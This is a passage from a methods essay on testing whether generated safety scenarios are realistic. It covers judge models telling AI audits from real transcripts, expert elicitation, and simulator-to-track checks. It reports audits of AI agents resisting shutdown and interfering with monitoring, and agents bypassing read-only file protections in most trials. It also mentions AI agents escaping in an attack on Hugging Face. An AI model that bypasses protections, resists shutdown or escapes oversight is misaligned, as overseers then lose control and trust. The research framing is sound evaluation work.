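A companion study, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, tried to make the user messages more realistic instead. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model with no chat training, many examples of real user messages and let the auditor request new ones from it. They tested this on 50 audits of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The win rate rose from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the first message, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it did not improve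 for whole audits. The share of transcripts in which the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a clue fell from 21% to 7%. However, the judge still cited harmful subject matter and conversations that followed a neat story, and testing one message at a time would have missed the latter problem.

### The penalty on severity

A more serious problem with the win rate than poor writing is that the judge rates some kinds of transcripts as more realistic than others even when all of them are real. Kissane and colleagues also ran the test on pairs of real transcripts, and Sonnet 4.5 ranked ordinary programming sessions as the most realistic, conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations next, and harmful requests last. The bias was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge. The companion study found the same bias against harmful content when Sonnet 4.5 mistook a real conversation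 for a test.

The penalty is partly a correct answer to the question that the judge receives. If $x$ is a transcript and $s$ its severity, the evidence that $x$ is real splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(s)}{p_{\text{test}}(s)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x\mid s)}{p_{\text{test}}(x\mid s)}$$

The first term compares how common that severity is in real use and in tests. The second compares how well the transcript fits real and generated examples of the same severity, which is what the tester wants to know. Suppose 1 real conversation in 10,000 contains a shutdown warning, while half of all audits do. An ideal judge shown one real conversation and one test, only one of which contains a warning, would put odds of about 10,000 to 1 on that one being the test, before considering how either is written. Those odds would stay the same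 even if the test were written perfectly and the second term were zero.

Adversarial search looks for severe scenarios, so the ones it finds will tend to have low win rates. The ordering spiral between the two hospital agents is an extreme case, because a judge who knows the real purchasing logs will pick it out every time, even if the simulator reproduces the agents faithfully.

Trying to raise the win rate can also soften the scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues have the auditor draft each move several times. A copy of the target criticises the drafts, the auditor revises them, and another copy of the target picks the most realistic version. They ran this on up to 149 seed instructions, and the target model was also the final judge.

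| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The revised audits were longer and more gradual, with less open harmful intent and less pressure to act. In one seed, the target monitors emissions at a power station. In the original audit of GPT-5.5, emissions were above the legal limit and a false report was about to reach the regulator. In the revised version, emissions stayed within permit limits, no false report was about to go out, and the manager was reachable. The revised version is easier to believe, but it no longer tests what the target does in an emergency.

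Some of the realism gains remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at audits that still followed their seed instructions closely, so softening does not explain all of the gains. They also found that greater realism increased the amount of misbehaviour audits drew out of some models and reduced it for others.

### A reference set matched for severity

The obvious remedy is to compare each audit with real transcripts of similar severity, so that both members of a pair have the same $s$. The first term then cancels, and the judge has to rely on the second. Kissane and colleagues partly did this with a mixed reference set of 10 programming sessions, 10 harmful requests and 10 conversations with vulnerable users. The harmful requests came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most audits of programming agents look nothing like a chat, so a judge can still use the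 type of conversation as a clue.

An audit's win rate also depends on whether it is compared with a mix of real records or only with those that resemble it. Suppose an audit of serious misconduct wins 45% of its comparisons with real misconduct and 15% of those with harmless sessions. Against 20 harmless sessions and 10 cases of misconduct, its overall win rate is 25%. A reader who saw only that figure might think the audit was a poor imitation, although it is nearly indistinguishable from real misconduct. The tester should report the two rates separately.

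The tester can also keep the mixed set and change the target score from 50% to the rate at which real harmful transcripts beat the others. If that rate is only 25%, an audit of the same kind that wins 20% of the time is doing well.

Generated and real sessions can also be matched by task. Ahlqvist and colleagues took 50 real sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave the auditor only the user's first message. The auditor had to invent the rest, and the judge compared the result with the original session in both orders. The tasks were ordinary, so the judge could not identify the audit by its severity. Even so, the best single technique had a win rate below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The low win rates in severe audits must therefore come partly from faults in the simulated environment, not only from the severity penalty.

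Matching doesn't work for the worst failures, where testers need it most, because they have few or no real counterparts. A hospital group might have records of three serious shortages, all caused by late deliveries. A judge comparing the ordering spiral with these would notice the different cause, but removing every mention of the cause from the logs would keep the judge from assessing the most important part of the scenario. Someone also has to grade the severity of each record, and two reasonable people could grade the same shortage differently.

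### Order, selection and the choice of judge

Menon, working in a mentoring programme for safety researchers in 2026, tested how stable the win rate is by pairing each of ten audit transcripts with each of ten real conversations. Five of the audits were about resisting shutdown and five about interfering with monitoring. Each pair appeared three times in each order, for 300 comparisons per scenario. The judges tended to rate whichever transcript came second as more realistic. The audits' win rate was higher when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. In one case, Opus called a transcript "the obvious test scenario" when it came first, but found authentic elements in it when it came second.

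Showing every pair in both orders is necessary, but it doesn't remove the judge's position bias. A judge that always names the second transcript as real would give every audit a balanced win rate (the average over both orders) of 50%, the same as a perfect imitation. Sonnet 4.5's balanced rates were between 28% and 45%, and Opus 4.5's were between 4.4% and 7%. Each balanced rate exceeds the rate when the audit comes first by half the gap between the two orders. For Opus, that half is about 4 points, so its audits rarely won when shown first. Testers should publish the win rate for each order, since a large gap shows that the judge is partly guessing by position.

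The same judges separated audits from real conversations much more clearly when they rated each transcript alone. No audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, so these scores predict that audits would have a win rate of zero in paired comparisons. Averaging three ratings removes some random error, which may explain part of the gap, and ten real conversations are a small sample. But the result makes it doubtful that paired comparisons show close to the most a model can detect. A model that sees the transcript alone, as a target does, might detect more.

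The win rate also depends heavily on the judge. When Kissane and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 as the target, the win rates barely moved, but changing the judge changed them greatly. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, where each target judged its own audits, ordinary Petri's win rate was 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7. A win rate from an old or small model is therefore weak evidence of how a newer one would judge the same scenario.

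After many rounds of revision, the share of pairs in which Haiku mistook the audit for the real transcript rose from 66% to 83%. This should not count as greater realism than a rate of 50%, because reversing Haiku's answers would identify the audit in 83% of pairs. The two kinds of transcript are therefore easy to tell apart, even though Haiku mislabels them.

Searching for scenarios with a high win rate also inflates the measured rate. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor try several versions of each scenario and kept the most realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions scored 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them, but 17.6% on comparisons with other real transcripts. A single ordinary audit scored 8.9%. For Opus 4.8, the chosen versions scored 4.6% on the comparisons used to choose them and 1.6% on the others, against 2.0% for a single audit, so the apparent gain disappeared.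 An adversarial search that includes the win rate in its reward needs a separate set of real records for the final score, and preferably a different judge.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also found circular rankings, in which the first transcript beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Such transcripts have no consistent order of realism, so developers should not choose which scenario to investigate based on small differences in win rate.

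### Continuing a real session

Continuation audits start from a real session, which avoids much of the difficulty of building a convincing scenario. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of work by programming agents. They cut each session at a natural break and let an auditor continue it for at most three exchanges. The seed instructions describe everyday temptations: a file that turns out to be read-only, a colleague's password within reach, or a user who asks questions without requesting changes.

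The realism test combined 10 real sessions with 3 targets and 3 seeds, giving 90 audits that each continued one of the sessions. The judge compared each audit with 30 other real sessions, 10 of which contained misbehaviour by the agent, so that misbehaviour alone would not identify the audit. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, and the original sessions had 0.43. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.040 to 0.015. Another 90 audits, built from scratch with the same seeds, had a win rate of 0.29. Cutting the continuations and the originals to equal length hardly changed their win rates, which were then 0.44 and 0.45 respectively.

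Comparison with the original session is a better standard than a 50% win rate because it accounts for the judge's preferences among real sessions. But the judge read the real opening together with the generated ending. Lim and Neo attribute 92% of the variation in win rates to differences between the ten sessions, and almost none to the seed or the target, so the score mainly reflects the real text. A stricter test would show the judge two endings to the same opening, one real and one generated.

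The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same low-cost model that wrote the generated user messages and command results. It gave audits built from scratch a rate of 0.29, far above the rates that stronger judges gave ordinary Petri audits in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment. The transcripts differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a stronger judge might well tell the generated continuations from real ones too. More reassuringly, no target in the full experiment's 900 audits said outright that it was in a test, and five were unsure, compared with one flagged session among 100 real ones.

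The method suits failures that begin in ordinary work. About seven in ten of these audits received the lowest possible score for exceeding the user's instructions, so the judge saw little severe behaviour that it could mark as unrealistic. A continuation that had to reach a disaster within three exchanges would have to change course much more abruptly. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also starts from real conversations, and identifies making simulated tool results realistic as a central remaining challenge.

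### Whether an indistinguishable event could happen

A judge who reads a transcript can check only what is written there. Suppose page 2 of a simulated purchasing log shows that a supplier holds 500 boxes, and page 40 shows that the supplier has shipped 900 without restocking. The log may read exactly like a real one, and a judge who doesn't add up the deliveries will accept it, but a short program that tracks the stock would reject it. In an audit, the auditor invents the output of each command, and the judge usually can't run the command to check it. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real code, the judge cited inconsistent command results slightly more often, even though the overall win rate rose. A high win rate is therefore evidence of naturalness, and testers still have to check feasibility separately.

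A low win rate is equally weak evidence that a scenario is impossible, because a real ordering spiral would also look unlike every earlier log. To find out whether such a spiral could happen, the hospital group should examine how each agent responds to the other's orders and whether the supplier's system would accept hundreds of orders an hour.

The win rate is more useful for the narrower question of how a system behaves once a situation arises. The probability of a failure is the probability that the situation arises multiplied by the probability that the system fails in it. If the target cannot tell the simulated situation from a real one, its behaviour there is better evidence for the second probability, but it provides no estimate of the first. In Lim and Neo's audits with a read-only file, the three targets tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of cases when no written rule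 forbade it. To estimate how often this happens in practice, a developer would also have to count how often agents encounter a locked file in real sessions.

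## Review by domain experts

The hospital group has no recorded ordering spirals to count, so it has to ask people who know the agents, the supplier and the wards, and then decide how much to trust their answers.

Domain experts know things that were not in the data used to fit a model. The supplier's software engineer may know that the ordering system accepts any number of orders from a hospital account, which would make the spiral possible. A pharmacist may know that wards go back to paper forms when the system slows down, which would end the spiral within an hour. A buyer may know about a change of port before it shows up in the delay figures.

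*The Scenario Culture* (2019), a methods paper on scenario analysis, adds a reason to use outsiders. Planners tend to write scenarios they already know and feel sure they can handle. An adversarial search isn't biased this way, but the people who choose which of its results to keep may well be.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say expert judgement is best suited to things that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also pass on a warning that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Two language-model agents reacting to each other come close to that case, so if the hospital group can test both agents against a dummy supplier, it should do that before asking for expert opinions.

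### Could it happen, how probable is it, and is it worth preparing for?

Testers often ask reviewers simply whether a scenario is realistic. That runs together three questions that different people should answer.

One well-informed person can settle whether a scenario could happen, because the question is about mechanisms. If an engineer shows that the supplier's system accepts at most ten orders an hour, the spiral is impossible, even if nine other reviewers found it convincing. Averaging all ten ratings would hide the engineer's finding.

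A probability needs to cover a range of outcomes over a period of time. *The Scenario Culture* gives the example of an energy scenario that fixes the price of electricity year by year. The real price will almost certainly not follow that exact path, so giving the path a probability is arguably meaningless. The hospital group should therefore ask for the chance of a week in which the two agents place more than 500 orders in an hour, rather than the chance of one particular log.

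Managers should decide whether to prepare for a scenario, because that depends on the harm and on the cost of the precaution. Suppose the spiral has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost £2 million. The expected loss is £10,000 a year, so an order cap that costs £1,000 a year is worth having. A colleague who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would still want the cap, because the expected loss would be £2,000 a year. A single realism score would not show that the two disagree about the probability but agree about what to do.

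### Cooke's method

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probabilities from people. The analysts define the questions precisely, write a protocol and pilot it, train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities, interview them, give them feedback and document the results. They then combine the answers. In the Delphi method, experts see each other's estimates and reasons and revise their own over several rounds. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts make separate estimates and then discuss them, and an impartial observer forms a consensus distribution. Discussion lets experts share knowledge, but it can also lead them to adopt the opinion of the most senior person.

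Roger Cooke's "classical model" combines the experts' answers by arithmetic instead. Each expert answers the target questions and also some calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the true answers to the calibration questions or will learn them soon, but the experts don't have them to hand. For a hospital, one such question might be how many of last March's deliveries arrived more than a week late. The expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question, so she should expect one true value in ten to fall outside her 5th-to-95th percentile range.

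Colson and Cooke work out what it means to miss more often. With ten questions, an accurate expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The full score also takes account of the medians. It sorts the true values into four bins, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them, and calculates

$$\text{accuracy}=P\Big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_i s_i\log\frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big)$$

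where $N$ is the number of calibration questions, $p_i$ the expected share in each bin and $s_i$ the actual share. The sum is the relative entropy that Breuer and Csiszár use to compare distributions. The result is roughly the chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges for some questions and sensible ones for others, so the analysts also give a score for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. Within a panel, information usually varies by a factor of about three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

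Suppose three people answer ten calibration questions for the hospital group. They also estimate the number of orders in the busiest hour of a severe shortage, and the last column gives the probability that each person's distribution gives to more than 500 orders.

| Reviewer | True values in the four bins | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Chance of over 500 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0, 4, 5, 1 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 74% | 2% |
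| Pharmacist | 0, 6, 4, 0 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 26% | 20% |
| Software engineer | 1, 2, 2, 5 | 0.0005 | 1.8 | 0% | 90% |

The weighted answer is about 7%. Equal weights would give 37%, mostly because of the engineer's high estimate. The weights are reliable only to the extent that the calibration questions resemble the target question, and the ten questions about deliveries may have tested the wrong skill. The engineer knows the agents best, so she may still be right.

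### Whether the weighting helps

The best evidence on weighting experts comes from 49 panels run since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights using about 80% of each panel's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels because its ranges were narrower. Its average accuracy was a little lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5.

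Averaging the experts' medians, which were their single best guesses, gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted method and 1.46 times as large as those of an equal-weight combination of the experts' full distributions. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, and the weighting cut the error by only about another 12%. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to 200.

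Combining experts' estimates properly means averaging their probabilities, not their percentiles. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely.

To test whether luck could explain the differences between experts, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times in an earlier version of the analysis, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the usual 5% test of accuracy.

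The weights depend heavily on which calibration questions are used, though. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight with some sets of questions and all of it with others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their cross-validation supports the method, not any particular set of weights. Cooke also invented the method he is evaluating. The tests use calibration questions because questions about the rare events people want to understand seldom have known answers.

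A hospital group with a handful of reviewers should probably report the weighted and equal-weight results together. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", so it makes sense only for the few scenarios that an expensive decision depends on.

### A good story raises the estimate

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

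The results published in 1983 include similar cases. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.36% to a dramatic rise in oil prices together with a 30% fall in American consumption, and 0.22% to the fall in consumption alone. Students gave 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 2.2% to a flood anywhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000. Other participants ranked possible findings of a police investigation, and "killed one of his employees" ranked higher when "to prevent him from talking to the police" was added.

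The forecasters have a partial defence, because each saw only one version and so none of them contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may also have reminded one group of a route to a diplomatic break that the other had overlooked, in which case the 0.14% estimate was too low. This defence doesn't apply to a health survey in which the same 147 students answered both questions. In that survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one.

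This is a serious problem for generated scenarios, because a language model can attach a fluent story to any failure that a search returns. The story for the spiral might include a named storm, an exhausted night manager and a misread email. Each added detail makes the scenario less probable but may make it sound more probable. A search that included reviewers' ratings in its reward would tend to add such details.

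Tversky and Kahneman also warn of the opposite mistake, underrating an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of 33%. Six unrelated faults with a 6% chance each produce at least one failure 31% of the time. The two are about equally probable, but a reviewer who reads one narrative at a time will never see the second, because it doesn't form a single story.

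### Remedies

Tversky and Kahneman found that two small changes to the health survey greatly reduced the error rate. It fell from 65% to 31% when students first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes. The students answered a question with two parts, so we can only guess how the changes would affect engineers reviewing a long causal chain, but both take almost no effort.

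For the spiral, reviewers could rate four steps: a surge triggers one very large order, the other agent treats it as a sign of shortage, the supplier's system accepts the flood of orders, and no staff member notices for an hour. They must rate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. Suppose the first three have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The chance that nobody notices might be 0.1 on an ordinary night, which gives 0.6% for the whole chain, and 0.6 when the wards are overflowing, which gives 3.6%.

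This remedy can also be abused. Many people are reluctant to rate any step above 90%, and at 90% each, ten steps multiply to 35% and twenty to 12%. Anyone who wants to dismiss an awkward scenario can do so by splitting it into enough steps. The group should agree on the steps before anyone rates them, and should remember that the product is the probability of only one route to the shortage.

Another precaution is to ask the reviewer for the probability of the outcome alone, show them the story, and then ask again for the probability of the outcome alone. If the estimate rises, the story drew attention to a route the reviewer had missed, which is a proper use of a narrative. The Basel Committee's requirement that a stress scenario come with a narrative still makes sense, because it helps people check that the scenario's parts fit together.

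Less evidence supports hiding a scenario's severity from reviewers. The language models that judged audits rated harmful transcripts as less realistic even when they were real. Human reviewers might do the same, or they might overrate the realism of frightening scenarios. To hide the severity, a driving clip can stop just before the impact, and a purchasing log just before the shelves are empty. A hospital group could test whether this matters by showing half its reviewers the shortened log and comparing the ratings. However, reviewers can often infer the outcome from the mechanism, and anyone deciding whether to prepare for the failure needs to know the harm.

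### How people have rated generated scenarios

There isn't much published evidence on human ratings. Song and colleagues surveyed 91 driving studies and found that most of the realism measures were automatic, and that only a few studies used human judgements such as "driving rationality".

*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), one of the larger attempts, had 51 people rate 12 videos of cars and pedestrians. The four videos from the paper's own generator had average scores between 3.96 and 4.08, which the researchers treated as nearly equivalent to real interactions. They dropped seven raters for inattention or for a systematic bias in their ratings. Excluding people who click at random is reasonable, but a rater who marks every video as fake may have noticed a real flaw in the videos.

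The paper reports substantial agreement among the other 44 reviewers, but its statistic measures the reliability of their average rating, which can be high even when individual reviewers disagree. If a single rating had a reliability of only 0.2, the average of 44 would have a reliability of 0.92. The reported statistic therefore doesn't show that a hospital group could rely on two or three reviewers.

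For *Text2Scenario* (2025), which turns written descriptions into driving tests, judges rated 23 of 368 generated scenarios. Their average score for driving rationality was 0.95, and their agreement was good, at 0.76. But a small random sample can miss the worst cases. If 18 of the 368 scenarios were absurd, a random sample of 23 would miss all of them about 30% of the time. A search for failures returns its most extreme results first, so reviewers should see those rather than a random selection.

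In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), thirty experienced drivers rated 12 videos of generated safety violations on a five-point scale. The question covered only the paths of the surrounding vehicles, so a strange manoeuvre by the tested car should not have lowered the score. Anyone who chose a rating below neutral had to explain why, and that explanation is more useful to a developer than the rating.

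People's realism ratings may also reflect how the simulation looks. Participants in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) commented on the surroundings, the design of the car and the scale of objects when they explained what made a simulated test feel realistic. Of their remarks about immersion, such as the view from the driver's seat, 16 were favourable and 2 were unfavourable. None of these features bears on whether the crash could happen, and showing the scenario in a plain view from above would remove most of them.

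There is even less evidence on whether people agree with the automatic measures. A useful study would have crash investigators rate the same clips that were scored with jerk limits and learned traffic models, including some real crashes that those measures reject. Ratings of the ordering spiral would deserve less trust than ratings of driving clips, because drivers know what traffic looks like, while very few people have watched two purchasing agents deal with a shortage.

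### How well experts have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress test judgement in a fast-changing field. In 2022, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, including domain experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

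In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

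In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey ended. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

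These misses are correlated, because one unexpectedly good generation of models raises scores on every benchmark at once. The tournament's experts also overestimated direct air capture, expecting it to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 when it removed 0.01 million, so experts don't always underestimate change. But a reviewer who rejects a scenario because "the agents can't do that" is making the kind of judgement that has recently gone wrong. The hospital group should write down the assumed limit beside each of these rejections and check it again whenever the agents' underlying model changes.

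Median forecasts in the tournament were also about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, which is a good reason to ask several reviewers. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-run risks, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would hardly have changed the panel's estimate of those risks. Weighting reviewers by their answers to calibration questions about next month's deliveries might likewise do little to change their combined judgment of the spiral.

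Simple rules that assumed no change, or a continuing trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule is no use for judging new failures, since it would reject all of them.

The wording of a question can also distort the answers. The blogger titotal argues in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that respondents on the institute's panel probably misread a long, complicated question about AI scenarios. The institute changed the wording in its document but maintains that its main findings stand. A reviewer given a three-page generated scenario could just as easily misread what is being asked about it.

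### Adding expert views to a fitted model

Experts often know something that a model doesn't capture but have no opinion about the rest. Entropy pooling adds what they know while changing the model as little as possible. De Meo (2019) applies it to the Italian economy, using a model fitted to past data to simulate many paths for growth, inflation and long-term interest rates. He then compares two ways of judging which severe paths are plausible: the Mahalanobis distance, and entropy pooling under three alternative expert views, each with its own economic story.

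Suppose the hospital group has simulated $J$ weeks, each with probability $p_j = 1/J$. Entropy pooling looks for new probabilities $q_j$ that solve

$$\min_q \sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j q_j=1,\quad \sum_{j\in A} q_j = v$$

where $A$ is the set of weeks that the expert has a view about and $v$ is the probability she gives it. If 50 of 10,000 simulated weeks have delays of more than 20 days, the model's probability for such delays is 0.5%. A buyer who has heard that the dockers are voting on a strike puts it at 5%. Each of the 50 weeks then becomes ten times as probable, and each of the others loses about 4.5% of its weight. If half of the 50 weeks also have a demand surge above 2, the chance of both together rises from 0.25% to 2.5%, although the buyer said nothing about demand. That is sensible only if a strike goes with the same demand as the delays in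 the old records, which an epidemic may have caused.

Reweighting can't produce an ordering spiral if none of the 10,000 weeks contains one. The group first has to add some, for example by running the two agents against each other in the simulator, and then mix the two sets:

$$P_{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{spiral}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the experts' probability that a spiral starts in a given week. Suppose more than 500 orders go unmet in 1 week in 10,000 under the fitted model, and in every week with a spiral. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, such weeks become about 11 times as common. If the reviewers' estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the answer runs from 2 weeks in 10,000 to about 101. The simulator can show how a spiral unfolds, but nearly all of that fiftyfold spread comes from the experts' estimates of how often one starts,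 so the group should publish the whole range.

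## Checking realism measures against failures that happened

Testers can check a realism measure against real events in two ways. In the forward check, they recreate the conditions of search-generated failures outside the simulator and count how many of the failures recur. In the backward check, they score failures that really happened, using only the data available beforehand, and count how many the measure would have rejected.

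### From the simulator to the test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early forward check on a self-driving car. In the simulator, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe.

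The researchers then took seven of the tests to a track in California, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road in front of a real car. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation. They ran these two a total of eight times, and five runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs were safe on the track.

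The recurrence rate is therefore 62.5% by run but 100% by test, because both unsafe tests failed at least once. Runs of the same test could differ widely. In one test, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. With only eight runs, the 95% confidence interval for the per-run rate is 24% to 91%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the runs coming from only two tests. More runs would have taken a lot of work, since the setup alone took about eight people half a day. The driving software also dated from January 2019, so these figures are not a guide to current cars.

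The track runs were still useful for finding faults. In the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers blame the software's planning for four of the six unsafe runs, in which it typically alternated between giving way and going ahead.

### Failures that the simulator misses

A forward check that starts only from simulated failures can't find the real failures that the simulator misses. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) looked for both kinds by testing disturbances to a robot's navigation in simulation and on the physical robot. The simulator predicted 67% of the disturbances that made the real robot fail. It missed the other 28, which implies that 86 disturbances caused real failures in all. Testers should therefore also try some scenarios that passed in simulation, as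 Fremont and colleagues did. They had one unsafe run from a test that was supposed to be safe, and it was a near miss.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real trials of AI agents that control smart-home devices. An advanced simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Checking only whether the light ended in the right state would have missed them. A second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with the first on every case both covered.

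That result weakens the case for an easier substitute for the forward check. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure that appears in all three of their driving simulators is a true defect in the software. Zhan and colleagues found shared false passes rather than shared false failures, so their result doesn't refute this assumption outright.

When a failure doesn't recur, the cause may also be hard to identify, because a track run tests the sensor signals, the traffic scenario, the vehicle's dynamics and the control policy all at once. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers' terms for the reality gap can refer to any of these.

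### Why recurrence does not measure frequency

A high recurrence rate is good evidence that the simulator reproduces the system's response to the conditions. It provides no evidence about how often those conditions arise, because the testers create them.

Fremont and colleagues drew the pedestrian's movements from uniform ranges they chose, such as a start between 7 and 15 seconds after the car began to move. The 2% is therefore the unsafe share of those ranges, not of real crossings. The track results would be the same whether pedestrians hesitate in this way at one crossing in a hundred or one in a million. Likewise, a shortage caused by the hospitals' surge of 40 standard deviations would recur every time in a test copy of the ordering system, however rare such surges are in practice.

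The forward check can still test whether a realism measure identifies failures with a realistic system response, but only if the tester also runs scenarios that the measure rejected. Suppose the tester runs 20 admitted and 20 rejected scenarios. If 15 of the admitted failures recur and only 5 of the rejected ones do, the measure has separated real responses from simulator artefacts. If 15 of each recur, the measure hasn't separated them, although it may still correctly identify far-fetched conditions.

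### Scoring a failure with earlier data

The backward check estimates how often a measure rejects failures that can happen:

$$\text{wrong rejection rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[m_{t_i}(x_i)<c\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ real failures, $m_{t_i}$ is the measure fitted only to data from before that failure, and $c$ is the plausibility limit, the lowest plausibility at which a stress test still admits a scenario. For example, a rule against leaving the road would have rejected real crashes in which cars left the road.

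Three recent failures show how the main measures might have performed. Only the likelihood result for the heatwave is based on published scores. The other entries are inferences from what investigators have reported.

| Failure | Likelihood | Distance | Naturalness | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heatwave, 2021 | Reject | Reject on temperature, admit on weather pattern | Admit | Divided |
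| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Reject | Admit the day, reject the cascade | Admit | Admit, if asked about high voltage |
| AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Reject | Reject in April, less clear by July | Reject | Admit an escape, reject its scale |

### The heatwave of 2021

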